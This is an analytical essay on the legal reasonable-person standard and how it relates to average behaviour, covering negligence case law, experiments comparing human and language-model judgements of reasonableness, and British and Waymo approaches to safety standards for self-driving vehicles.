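Courts rarely have good figures for $P$, and putting a price on a death or a lost limb is contentious. The formula also treats $500 saved by the operator and $500 lost by a stranger as equal, although many people think we owe more care to those who don't benefit from the risk. American courts do not have to use it. On Gardner's view, the reasonable person standard is no more tied to this kind of calculation than to any other theory of what justifies an action. The formula is one way to fill in the normative standard, and it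 matters here mainly because it gives an answer without measuring what most people do.

### Tugs without radios

In the Second Circuit case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand had already considered the defence that everybody does it. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow eventually sank.

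The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. The morning forecast said that easterly winds would increase, and the evening one said they would become "fresh to strong". The tugs received neither, because the only radios on board were the masters' private sets, which did not work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a report like the evening one.

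Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, and only one company on that coast did. Hand wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure". A whole trade might have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He reasoned that a good radio cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave warnings that a tug could get in no other way. This is close to the reasoning of his later formula, though without figures. The court held the tugs liable and also faulted the barges, which leaked and had pumps that failed.

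Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, though later lawyers often treat the case as one in which a whole trade lagged behind. Because some owners had thought radios necessary, the court could say that those owners were right and "the others too slack". Hand's sentence about universal disregard states the principle clearly, but it went further than the case required.

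### Doctors and professional opinion

For a long time, English courts deferred more to professions, especially medicine. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient with depression had received electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The doctor used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints, and the patient broke bones during the convulsions. Doctors disagreed about both precautions, which had risks of their own. The judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he had followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper, even if other doctors disagreed. The jury found for the hospital.

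Even this rule did not make the average doctor the standard, because following the practice of a responsible minority could be enough to clear a doctor of negligence. In the tug case, the few owners who supplied radios helped to show that the others were negligent, but under *Bolam* a few responsible doctors who left out a precaution could protect everyone else who left it out. The rule therefore risked letting a profession approve its own bad habits.

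The House of Lords addressed this danger in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered severe brain damage after a doctor failed to come when called. The experts disagreed about whether a doctor who had come should have put a tube into his windpipe. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that expert support for a practice is not enough unless it has a logical basis, meaning that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He thought a court would seldom reject the considered views of medical experts, and the hospital won. Gardner notes that the court nevertheless endorsed Hand's point that professional standards are relevant but can be overridden.

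In both countries, therefore, custom is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. A defendant who followed the usual practice has a good argument, but a claimant can defeat it by showing that the practice itself was careless.

### Why custom is evidence at all

Courts listen to evidence about common practice even though the reasonable person is not the average person, partly because practice shows what is possible. A tug owner cannot easily say that radios are too expensive or unreliable if another company already supplies them. People who do a job every day have also seen many things go wrong, while a judge sees one accident, after it has happened, and may overestimate how easy it was to prevent.

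How much we can learn from a custom depends on who pays for the accidents. In the example of the $500 precaution, if the operators themselves bear the $100,000 loss and nine in ten still leave the precaution out, we should suspect that the real risk is lower than 1% or that the precaution doesn't work well. If strangers bear the loss, we learn much less, because each operator saves $500 by leaving the precaution out whether or not the risk is worth taking. Menlove's insurance had a similar effect, because it reduced his own share of the loss but not the loss of the cottages.

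Common practice is also weaker evidence when people copy one another. The tug court relied on the conduct of four other tows that had taken shelter at the breakwater after the morning forecast. Hand valued this as the opinion of impartial experts who had faced the same decision and acted on it. As in Galton's ox competition, the masters were all judging one thing, the danger ahead. But one master decided first, and the other three came in after him, partly because of his example. Hand acknowledged that this made the four tows weaker evidence than four separate judgements, though the masters had also had the forecast or something like it. Similarly, a custom that thousands of people follow may have begun with a handful of decisions.

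A custom can also become a poor guide over time. A practice that was sensible when radios were expensive may continue for years after they become cheap. Hand worried about this kind of delay, which a survey of current practice cannot detect.

### Reasonable but not perfect

The reasonable person takes more care than many real people but is not perfect. The English legal scholar Percy Winfield wrote that such a person lacks "the courage of Achilles, the wisdom of Ulysses or the strength of Hercules" and cannot see the future. The reasonable person does not anticipate every kind of folly, but guards against other people's negligence when experience shows it to be common.

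Williams seems to contradict this, because he thought judges set the standard by "the nearly perfect man". One of his examples was the master of a small motor vessel on the Thames who fainted at the wheel after eating bad tinned salmon. The master had felt well until then, but the judge held him negligent for not having someone on deck who could take over. Williams doubted that anyone could apply this rule on land, where it would require a spare driver on every bus.

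Most of the disagreement goes away if we separate ability from consistency. Winfield's list is about abilities, and the reasonable person's eyesight, strength and foresight are ordinary. Williams was mainly thinking of consistency. The reasonable person uses these abilities every time, which no real person does. The vessel case is harder to explain this way because it seems to require unusual foresight as well, and it may have been too strict.

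The tug case shows how far the standard allows for imperfect decisions. Once the gale had begun, turning back might have been worse than going on, and Hand held that a master's decision stands unless he makes a plain error. He also accepted that even the evening forecast "scarcely foretold" a gale of forty to fifty miles an hour. The court found the tugs at fault for missing a warning they could have got cheaply, but it did not expect their masters to predict the storm without it.

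A. P. Herbert, in a spoof judgment that Gardner quotes, mocked the reasonable man as an "excellent but odious character" without a single human weakness. Gardner answers that a court uses the reasonable person for one question at a time, and that somebody who is reasonable in one respect can fall short in another. For example, a person who commits a crime under a terrible threat may have good reason to be afraid. The criminal defence of duress may excuse the crime because of that fear, but the fear does not justify it. Reasonable people can also make reasonable mistakes.

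### Who gets a different standard

Courts adjust the standard for some people. They generally compare a child with a reasonable child of the same age. However, Ahmed (2021) writes in *The Standard of the Reasonable Person in Determining Negligence* that South African courts apply the adult standard to any child they find mature enough to be accountable. Courts also make allowances for physical disability. Holmes wrote that the law does not require a blind man to see, but that it does require him to take his blindness into account when he decides what to do. Someone who knows he has very poor eyesight and drives anyway is therefore negligent. A person may not be negligent, however, if he has an illness he could not have known about. In *Mansfield v Weetabix*, the English Court of Appeal found that a driver had not been negligent because he did not know that his blood sugar was dangerously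 low.

The standard is higher for skilled work, and it depends more on the task than on the person doing it. An electrician has to work like a reasonable electrician. A householder who does a small carpentry job at home has to show the skill of a reasonably competent carpenter, and a learner driver in England has to meet the standard of a qualified driver. The standard of the careful and competent driver in Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles also depends on the task.

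The law makes no allowance for poor judgement. Holmes gave a practical reason for treating it differently from blindness. Everyone can recognise blindness and see which precautions it makes impossible, but courts cannot measure exactly how hasty or foolish a person is. This reasoning is harsh when a mental impairment causes the poor judgement. Holmes thought severe insanity should be an excuse if it made a person incapable of following the rule. Ahmed reports that English, American and French law nevertheless hold people with mental impairments to the ordinary standard, while South African law excuses those who could not tell right from wrong or act on the difference.

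Courts can also lower the standard without meaning to. The legal scholar Mayo Moran, whom Gardner and Ahmed both discuss, found that judges often excused boys who had knowingly played in dangerous ways, because they thought it natural for boys to give in to temptation. They seldom made the same allowance for girls, even for less dangerous behavior. Moran concluded that in practice the standard often becomes one of "ordinariness", and she proposed that courts drop the imaginary person and consider whether the defendant paid proper attention to others' interests. Menlove would fail that test too, since he knew about the danger and put his own interests first. Another scholar, Mullender, answered that the concept is sound and that some judges apply it badly. But the judges in Moran's cases were already supposed to apply a standard of reasonableness, and they still excused boys for behavior they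 thought was normal for boys.

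## What people and language models judge to be reasonable

Judges distinguish the reasonable person from the average person, but in many trials ordinary people on a jury decide what was reasonable. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how people use the everyday word "reasonable" and the related word "normal". More recently, researchers have asked language models the same kinds of questions.

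### Normal amounts

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal and a third gave the normal amount. For television, the mean answers were 4 hours for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3 for the normal amount, so people seem to consider the average amount more than normal. For lies told in a week, the answers were about 24, 3 and 8 respectively.

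The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, while about a third would be expected to by chance. One exception was cheating on taxes, where the normal amount was $637, slightly more than the supposed average of $605 and much more than the ideal of $136. The ideal also had much less influence when other people rated amounts as large or small. Their answers implied that television viewing begins to count as a large amount at about 3.8 hours, just below the average.

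Since these results only show a correlation, Bear and Knobe also ran an experiment with an invented hunting tool called a stagnar. They showed 302 people 100 stagnars of different lengths, each with a grade for how well it worked, and varied which lengths were common and which earned the best grades. Some participants then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar, and both the common lengths and the well-graded ones influenced the length they chose. Other participants had to produce an average stagnar, and their choices did not shift towards the well-graded lengths. People could therefore tell the average from the ideal when asked for the average, but they mixed the two when asked what is normal.

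### Reasonable amounts

Tobia, in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), used the same method to study reasonableness. In the main experiment, 217 people answered questions about 13 quantities that matter in law. One group gave the average amount, another the ideal amount and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group was told to imagine judging in a legal setting, for instance as a juror, and gave the legally reasonable amount. The table shows the mean answers for eight of the quantities.

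| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Weeks of delay to a building project | 13.6 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighbourhood | 29.9 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Interest rate on a loan (%) | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 12.8 | 22.2 | 18.5 |
| Weeks to return a product bought online | 3.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
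| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 30.9 |
| Hours to think about a risky business offer | 17.8 | 32.3 | 33.3 |

The legally reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities. The exceptions were the business offer in the last row and the likelihood that a polluting company will pollute again. The pollution question is odd because its answer is a prediction rather than a standard of conduct.

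Where the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal varied by quantity. It was about three-quarters of the way from the average to the ideal for the wait before a trial, but about two-fifths for a landlord's notice. Across all 13 quantities, the ideal had nearly twice the weight of the average in predicting the legally reasonable amount. When Tobia left out the legal instructions and asked only for the reasonable amount, the ideal alone predicted the answers almost as well as the ideal and the average together. The evidence for a mixture of the two is stronger for Bear and Knobe's 20 everyday quantities, where the average and the ideal had similar weights. Tobia gave those quantities to two smaller groups, and the reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal for 17 of them without the legal instructions and 18 with them.

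The averages in the table are guesses, and the experiment did not measure how long defendants actually wait for trial. This matters if people's idea of what is reasonable depends on what they think is common. Somebody who overestimates how often drivers speed may be too lenient towards a driver who speeds.

The figures are also group means, and each person gave only one kind of answer. If half of the participants took "reasonable" to mean average and the other half took it to mean ideal, the mean would still be in between, although no individual had mixed the two. The stagnar experiment, in which Bear and Knobe analysed individual answers, is some evidence against this explanation. Of the normal lengths that people chose, 47% were between the average and the ideal, more than the third expected by chance but still a minority.

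Tobia considers another alternative, in which people disagree about the ideal and settle on the average of the plausible ideals. The reasonable amount should then be above the ideal about as often as below it, but it was usually on the same side of the ideal as the average amount.

### Three hybrid theories

Tobia concludes that people use "reasonable" in a sense that is partly statistical and partly normative, and that courts should do the same.

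A court that uses a corrected ideal starts with the best possible conduct and relaxes the standard to account for what people actually do. Tobia finds something like this in the work of the legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky, who places due care somewhere between the highest degree of diligence and gross negligence. The standard is a hybrid only if the reason for relaxing it is statistical, so a court that arbitrarily required 80% of the ideal would not be using a hybrid.

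With a corrected average, the court starts from common practice and departs from it where the practice is seriously wrong. With a blended standard, the court considers both common practice and good practice in every case. Tobia does not choose among these three versions.

One argument for a hybrid standard comes from cases about misleading advertisements, where courts ask whether a reasonable consumer would be deceived. It would be strange to consider only what ought to deceive people and ignore what does, and some courts require a consumer survey or similar evidence. Perhaps an even better example is provocation, a partial defence that can reduce murder to manslaughter if a reasonable person might have lost control. An ideal person would not kill because of an insult, so under a purely normative standard the defence seems to cover nothing. But if it covered every provocation that commonly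 leads to violence, it would excuse too much.

Tobia also reads the case of the tugs without radios as a hybrid. Typical owners did not have every new safety device, an ideal owner would have had all of them, and the reasonable owner was in between. This reading is less convincing. Judge Hand used other owners' conduct as evidence that radios were worth having, and a juror could use an average in the same way. If criminal trials take 17 weeks to begin on average, that suggests 7 weeks may be hard to achieve, and a juror who wants the shortest feasible wait could sensibly answer 10. The answer would be between the average and the ideal even though the juror's standard was entirely normative.

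There is also a gap between how people judge and how they should judge. Tobia tries to bridge it with legal theories on which a word in law should keep its ordinary meaning. But Moran found that judges excused dangerous play by boys because they thought it was normal for boys. Those judges also blended what is usual with what is acceptable, and few people would defend their reasoning on the ground that it comes naturally.

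These experiments weaken the case for a strict division between the average and the reasonable, because the people who apply the legal standard mix the two. This is a problem for anyone who asks a panel to decide whether an AI system's error rate is reasonable. Suppose the panel's ideal is that nobody misses a fracture on an X-ray, and its members settle halfway between that ideal and what they believe doctors do. If they believe that doctors miss 5% of fractures, they will accept 2.5%. If they then learn that the figure is 10%, they will accept 5%, even though a missed fracture harms a patient just as much as before. An evaluator who wants an independent judgement of what is acceptable should therefore collect data on average performance separately.

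### How language models answer

Some lawyers have suggested using language models to estimate what ordinary people think. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom wrote that he had once thought it ludicrous to use them to interpret legal texts, but had moved to "a pretty firm 'maybe'". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) tested whether models and people agree about what is reasonable.

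The researchers used Tobia's 13 questions and added 12, including how long a traffic stop should take and how long an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors. They asked about half of their 500 human participants for reasonable amounts and the rest for ideal ones. They then asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amounts, telling them to reply with a number and no reasoning. Each model got each question 20 times, for up to 520 answers per question. All the models dated from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may answer differently.

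Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally tracked human judgements. Model and human answers differed by a statistically significant amount on 23 of the 25 questions, but most of the differences were moderate. One of their measures is the probability that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 50% means that neither tends to be higher. This probability differed significantly from 50% on 19 questions, but it was above 80% or below 20% on only four. On the other two of the 25 questions, about construction delays and about inappropriate comments by a coworker, they found no significant difference on any test.

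They also write that no mean or median answer from the models was "wildly divergent" from the human one. That is hard to accept when the median answer for how many days the government can detain an immigrant to deport them was 10 among humans and 90 among models.

The models' answers usually varied less than people's. Patel and colleagues measured the spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of an answer from the group's median. Of the 22 questions for which they list it, the models had a smaller spread than people on 13, the same spread on four and a larger one on five. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a public park, the spread was $75 for people and zero for the models, because at least half of the model answers were exactly $50. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. The researchers say the models treated a flexible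 legal standard like a fixed rule. Immigrant detention was again an exception, with a spread of 60 days for the models and 8 for people.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers one explanation for narrow spreads. Instruction tuning trains a text predictor to follow requests as an assistant. The paper finds that models with this training can describe how answers vary in a population but do not reproduce that variation when they answer one call at a time. If so, 500 identical answers do not show that a question has an obvious answer or that the models lack information about human disagreement. Researchers may learn more about that disagreement by asking for the whole distribution at once.

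### Whose view of reasonableness?

On several questions, the models' answers were more favourable to governments and companies than people's were.

| Question | Median human answer | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation (days) | 10 | 90 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 15 | 5 |
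| Likelihood that a polluting company will pollute again (%) | 50 | 30 |
| Ban on working for competitors (months) | 6 | 12 |

But the pattern is not uniform. The models tended to set a lower price than people did for a permit to demonstrate, which favours the demonstrators over the city, and they tended to accept fewer data breaches at a technology company. Patel and colleagues did not write the questions to detect this kind of bias, and they call for further research. The models may also have taken some answers from existing law, such as the 90 days that American immigration law generally gives the government to remove somebody after a final order. Even then, they would have answered a question about what is reasonable with what is usual or permitted.

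The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and people with a bachelor's degree than to those of other participants. Patel and colleagues treated each set of 25 answers as a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning that they had the same pattern. The largest of the four gaps was for education, with an average similarity of 0.706 for people with a degree and 0.687 for people without one. For men and women the figures were 0.702 and 0.695. The gaps are statistically significant, but the researchers compared thousands of resampled lists, and with that many comparisons even a trivial gap can be significant. The direction was the same for every family of models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

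### The pull of the ideal

Patel and colleagues asked people for ideal amounts to see whether the models leaned towards them. They plotted these answers next to the others but did not report a statistical test comparing them. A rough comparison with Tobia's figures suggests that the models do not lean consistently in one direction. The models' median wait for a trial, 12 weeks, is between the average and the ideal that Tobia's participants gave. Their median for safety spending, 5% of profits, is lower than both.

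Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested for this pull directly in *Exploring Value Biases*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind for 36 everyday quantities. The first number was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of them, and the researchers take this as evidence that values influence the model's answers.

However, many of the individual answers make this result hard to trust. GPT-4's mean spontaneous answer was 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day and 3.6 for the times a person checks a phone. The model seems to have answered almost every question with a small number. The ideal was zero for 19 of the 36 quantities, including lies and parking tickets, so small numbers would often be on the ideal side by accident.

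A test with an invented hobby called glubbing avoids some of this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave the model 100 examples of weekly glubbing hours, with a mean of about 45 and grades that favoured either high or low numbers. The model reported the average accurately. But *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the team's page about its later work, reports that when they asked for the first number that came to mind, the answer shifted towards the well-graded end. This resembles what people did with the stagnars, although the model had the examples in front of it and the people had to remember them.

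The later study, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), extended the work to 500 concepts and 15 models. It found the same drift towards the ideal, which was stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. The models' ideals often differed from people's. In one test, GPT-4 acted as a doctor, and its estimates of patients' recovery times tended to be shorter than the average it had given. A hospital that treated those estimates as typical might send patients home too early.

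### Simulated jurors

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, is more optimistic about using models to learn how ordinary people think. A model trained on many legal texts can recite the Hand formula without reasoning as a juror would, so Arbel used situations that were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. A model that sees two versions of a case together may also adjust its answers to look consistent. To prevent this, Arbel ran each case in a separate session, with no memory of the others, and randomly assigned sessions to versions, as a randomised trial does with participants.

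Arbel repeated three published studies of human judgement, on negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 decisions simulated with language models. The models reproduced the main patterns in all three. When they judged negligence, they gave more weight to whether other people took a precaution than to its costs and benefits, as the human participants had. They also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair, which is closer to the view of ordinary consumers than to that of legal professionals.

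The simulation succeeded on negligence, but the result is also a reason to be careful about using it. It suggests that a good simulation of ordinary jurors will also reproduce their deference to common practice, even in a case like that of the tugs. Arbel also found that the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, and sometimes exaggerated or understated an effect. That is a serious limitation for anyone who needs a number, such as an acceptable error rate.

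Arbel presents the method as an empirical reference, like a dictionary, and not as the final authority. A court could use it to check a guess about how consumers understand an advertisement, and would then have to justify departing from the ordinary view. This use is sensible because the question is mainly about what people believe. But an accurate report of public opinion does not settle whether the police may keep somebody at the roadside for 15 minutes.

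### A typical answer is still a statistic

If an evaluator asks a model many times what is reasonable and adopts the median answer as the standard, the evaluator is treating an average as an ideal, as Quetelet did. The median only describes what the model tends to say, and it would change if a company retrained the model. The step from average to ideal is easy to overlook because the word "reasonable" in the question makes the answer sound like a normative judgement.

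When many people judge separately how long a trial should take, their median answer is some evidence of what is reasonable, just as the median guess was evidence of the ox's weight. A median from language models is weaker evidence, because repeated answers from one model are not separate judgements and different models may share the same mistakes. The 520 answers about a landlord's notice are therefore much weaker evidence than answers from 520 people who had each thought about it. More answers would not have corrected the median of 90 days for detention if the models had taken that figure from a statute. To decide whether 90 days is reasonable, somebody would have to consider why the government needs that long and what detention does to the detained person.

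## The average driver and the careful and competent driver

Driving is the main case in which governments have had to choose between the average person and the reasonable person as the yardstick for an AI system. Robotaxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and police crash records show how human drivers do on the same streets. Britain has made the careful and competent driver its standard in an Act of Parliament. The main alternative is the average driver, which several developers of self-driving vehicles prefer.

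### Positive risk balance

A self-driving fleet has a positive risk balance if it causes less total harm than the human driving it replaces. Suppose a fleet drives $m$ miles with $r_S$ crashes per mile, and people would otherwise have driven the same miles with $r_H$ crashes per mile. The number of crashes avoided is

$$m(r_H - r_S),$$

which is positive whenever the fleet's rate is below the human one, even if the difference is only 1%. Fuller versions also weight crashes by severity, so that a death counts for more than a dented bumper.

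In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, published a joint report on self-driving vehicles. The British motor industry's trade body had told them that the threshold should be "a positive risk balance while avoiding unreasonable risks", a formula from an international technical report. The second half matters because a fleet could reduce total harm and still take unreasonable risks.

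### Waymo's crash rates

The largest published comparison comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The British government's consultation paper cites results for 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo has since extended the results to 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles.

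| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were therefore in roughly 180 injury crashes, while the benchmark predicts a little over 1,000. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with a predicted 58 or so. The fleet has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths alone.

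To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police records of passenger vehicles that crashed in the counties where the company operates. They leave out freeways and divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles people drove on the remaining roads. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

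People don't report every crash to the police, but robotaxi companies must report even minor contact that causes damage. The researchers therefore raise the human rate for injury crashes, using a government estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers don't adjust the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

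Crashes are also easy to confuse with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts the crashes its own cars are in, so its rate is comparable with the second figure. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the lower number would make it look much worse than it is.

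The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures include crashes that were entirely somebody else's fault, so they measure involvement in crashes and are weak evidence of how well the cars drove in each one. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

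### Who is in the average?

The benchmark of 3.77 combines places with very different crash rates. The human rate for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A system with a rate of 4 in both cities would have injury crashes less often than the average driver in San Francisco and about twice as often as the average driver in Phoenix.

The average also combines very different drivers. The two Law Commissions describe the average driver as based on everyone on the road, from the safe to "the distracted, drowsy, drunk, drugged or disqualified". According to Waymo, speeding and impaired or distracted driving are among the leading causes of fatal crashes in the United States.

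A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would remove this problem, but nobody has the figures for it. A crash rate needs both a number of crashes and a number of miles. Police may note that a driver in a crash was drunk, but there is no good record of how many miles people drive drunk or sober. Waymo gives this as a reason for using all drivers in its published rates. (When it tests its software, it also uses a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the road.)

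Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes may be lower than that of careful drivers as well as average ones. If careful drivers had only a fifth of the average rate, they would have about 0.75 injury crashes per million miles, slightly more than Waymo's 0.67. But a system that was 10% better than average would have more than four times as many injury crashes per mile as those careful drivers. Which drivers are included in the average matters most for systems that only just beat it, and regulators most need a standard for those systems.

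Old cars make the human average worse too. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, compared Waymo's robotaxis with all human-driven vehicles and separately with those from model years 2018 to 2021. The robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newer ones. These figures imply that people in the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers overall. A system 10% safer than the average driver could therefore be more dangerous than an ordinary person in a recent car.

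The replacement premise, that replacing human drivers with the system leaves everything else unchanged, is harder to check. In September 2026 Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. It got this figure by subtracting its injury crashes from the number predicted by the benchmark, which assumes that average drivers would have driven the same miles. But some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars drove some of the miles without a passenger.

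Waymo answers this worry by saying that total travel would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That threshold can't be right, because if all its miles were additional, every crash would be too. The net effect depends on how much human driving each robotaxi mile replaces. At Waymo's rate, injury crashes fall as long as 100 robotaxi miles replace more than 18 miles of average human driving, which seems very likely. For a system that is 10% better than average, the figure is 90 miles.

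Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software, using a structured argument called a safety case that is meant to show the absence of unreasonable risk. It does not treat the comparison as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### Three candidate standards

Before their 2022 report, the two Law Commissions asked the public and the industry which of three standards self-driving vehicles should meet, and received 89 responses.

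| Standard | Responses in favour |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 |
| Overall, safer than the average human driver | 24 |
| A variation on these, or another approach | 38 |

Supporters of the average mostly argued that a stricter standard would delay the benefits. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, called the average a realistic goal. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested starting at 5% to 10% better than human drivers and then raising the requirement by another 5% every other year. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre, since the industry had promised large savings.

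The few who chose the middle option thought it was easier to measure than careful driving. Others proposed different comparisons. Cycling UK proposed that a self-driving vehicle should never drive in a way that would lose a person points in a driving test. The research centre Thatcham suggested comparing it with a competent person driving a car with the best driver assistance available. Some said a self-driving bus should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles in general.

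Nobody argued that economic or social benefits would justify more road injuries. People disagreed about how large the safety improvement had to be, and part of the disagreement was about what kind of risk driverless cars pose. People tolerate familiar risks that they choose for themselves more readily than new ones that others impose on them, and driverless cars impose a new risk on pedestrians who haven't chosen it.

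The Law Commissions also saw a problem with a low standard that is unrelated to the size of the risk. When a drunk driver kills somebody, society treats it as a crime, and courts often imprison the driver. If a self-driving fleet only had to match average results, occasional crashes of the kind drunk drivers cause would be "an acceptable part of the enterprise". The Law Commissions concluded that the choice of standard was political and left it to ministers.

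### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Parliament settled much of the question in section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The section requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be framed with a view to securing two results:

- authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers;
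- Britain's roads will be safer with these vehicles than without them.

The first aim is a normative standard for the vehicles. The second is a positive risk balance for the whole country, which is broader than a crash rate per mile because it depends on how much people travel and whose driving the vehicles replace. A fleet of careful vehicles could in principle fail the second aim, for example by drawing people away from trains, and a fleet slightly better than average could meet the second aim but fail the first. The Act does not use the average to show that driving is acceptable, but it still uses the actual level of road safety to check that the country is better off.

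In June 2026 the government published a draft of the principles for consultation. Its paper, *Automated vehicles*, sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and describes this as higher than the average driver's standard. An earlier government plan had proposed much the same standard, with 56% of respondents in favour and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions.

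The government gives several reasons for not setting a standard above careful and competent. Nobody has defined one, and many of the behaviours people suggested for it were the same as those they suggested for careful and competent driving. A higher British standard would also go beyond the international rules, which could delay the vehicles and their benefits.

The first reason is weak because, according to the same paper, no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. Higher standards for human drivers also already exist. Participants in the government's own research proposed the advanced driving exam, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners. The argument about delay is better, and it does not depend on whether anyone can define the higher standard.

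### Behaviours and numbers

The draft defines careful and competent driving by behaviours, not by a crash rate. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, driving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. Another principle is that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group.

The government considered numerical targets, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided there would be too little data. A rough calculation supports this. If a fleet has no serious crashes in $n$ million miles, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$ per million. A fleet would therefore need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it beats the American benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Britain has no self-driving vehicles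 operating at scale, and trials there are small. Crash statistics also come too late to help with the decision to authorise a vehicle.

Behaviours are easier to test in advance, but we still need evidence that they make vehicles safe. The government believes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible for people, whose failings we know well, but a vehicle could pass every test of ordinary driving and then misread something that no person would. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence warned that automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations, according to the government's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles*.

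The tenth principle uses an average again. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Quetelet's critic similarly suggested that the standard of health should be the average of healthy people. An average of such drivers is better than one that includes drunk drivers, but somebody has to make a normative decision about who belongs in the group before calculating it. It is also hard to calculate in practice, as Waymo describes, because nobody knows how many miles these drivers cover.

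The standard also leaves open how far a machine may share a human driver's ordinary limits. Some respondents to the call for evidence noted that courts accept 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a person to notice a hazard and react. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 21 metres in that time. A vehicle that was able to react in half a second but took 1.6 seconds would match a careful person, but could still hit somebody it could have avoided. Those respondents thought automated vehicles should react in less than 1.6 seconds.

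### What the public understood

The government also commissioned public workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, with one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each place. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) found that many participants thought the phrase "careful and competent" was ambiguous at first, but they broadly accepted the standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

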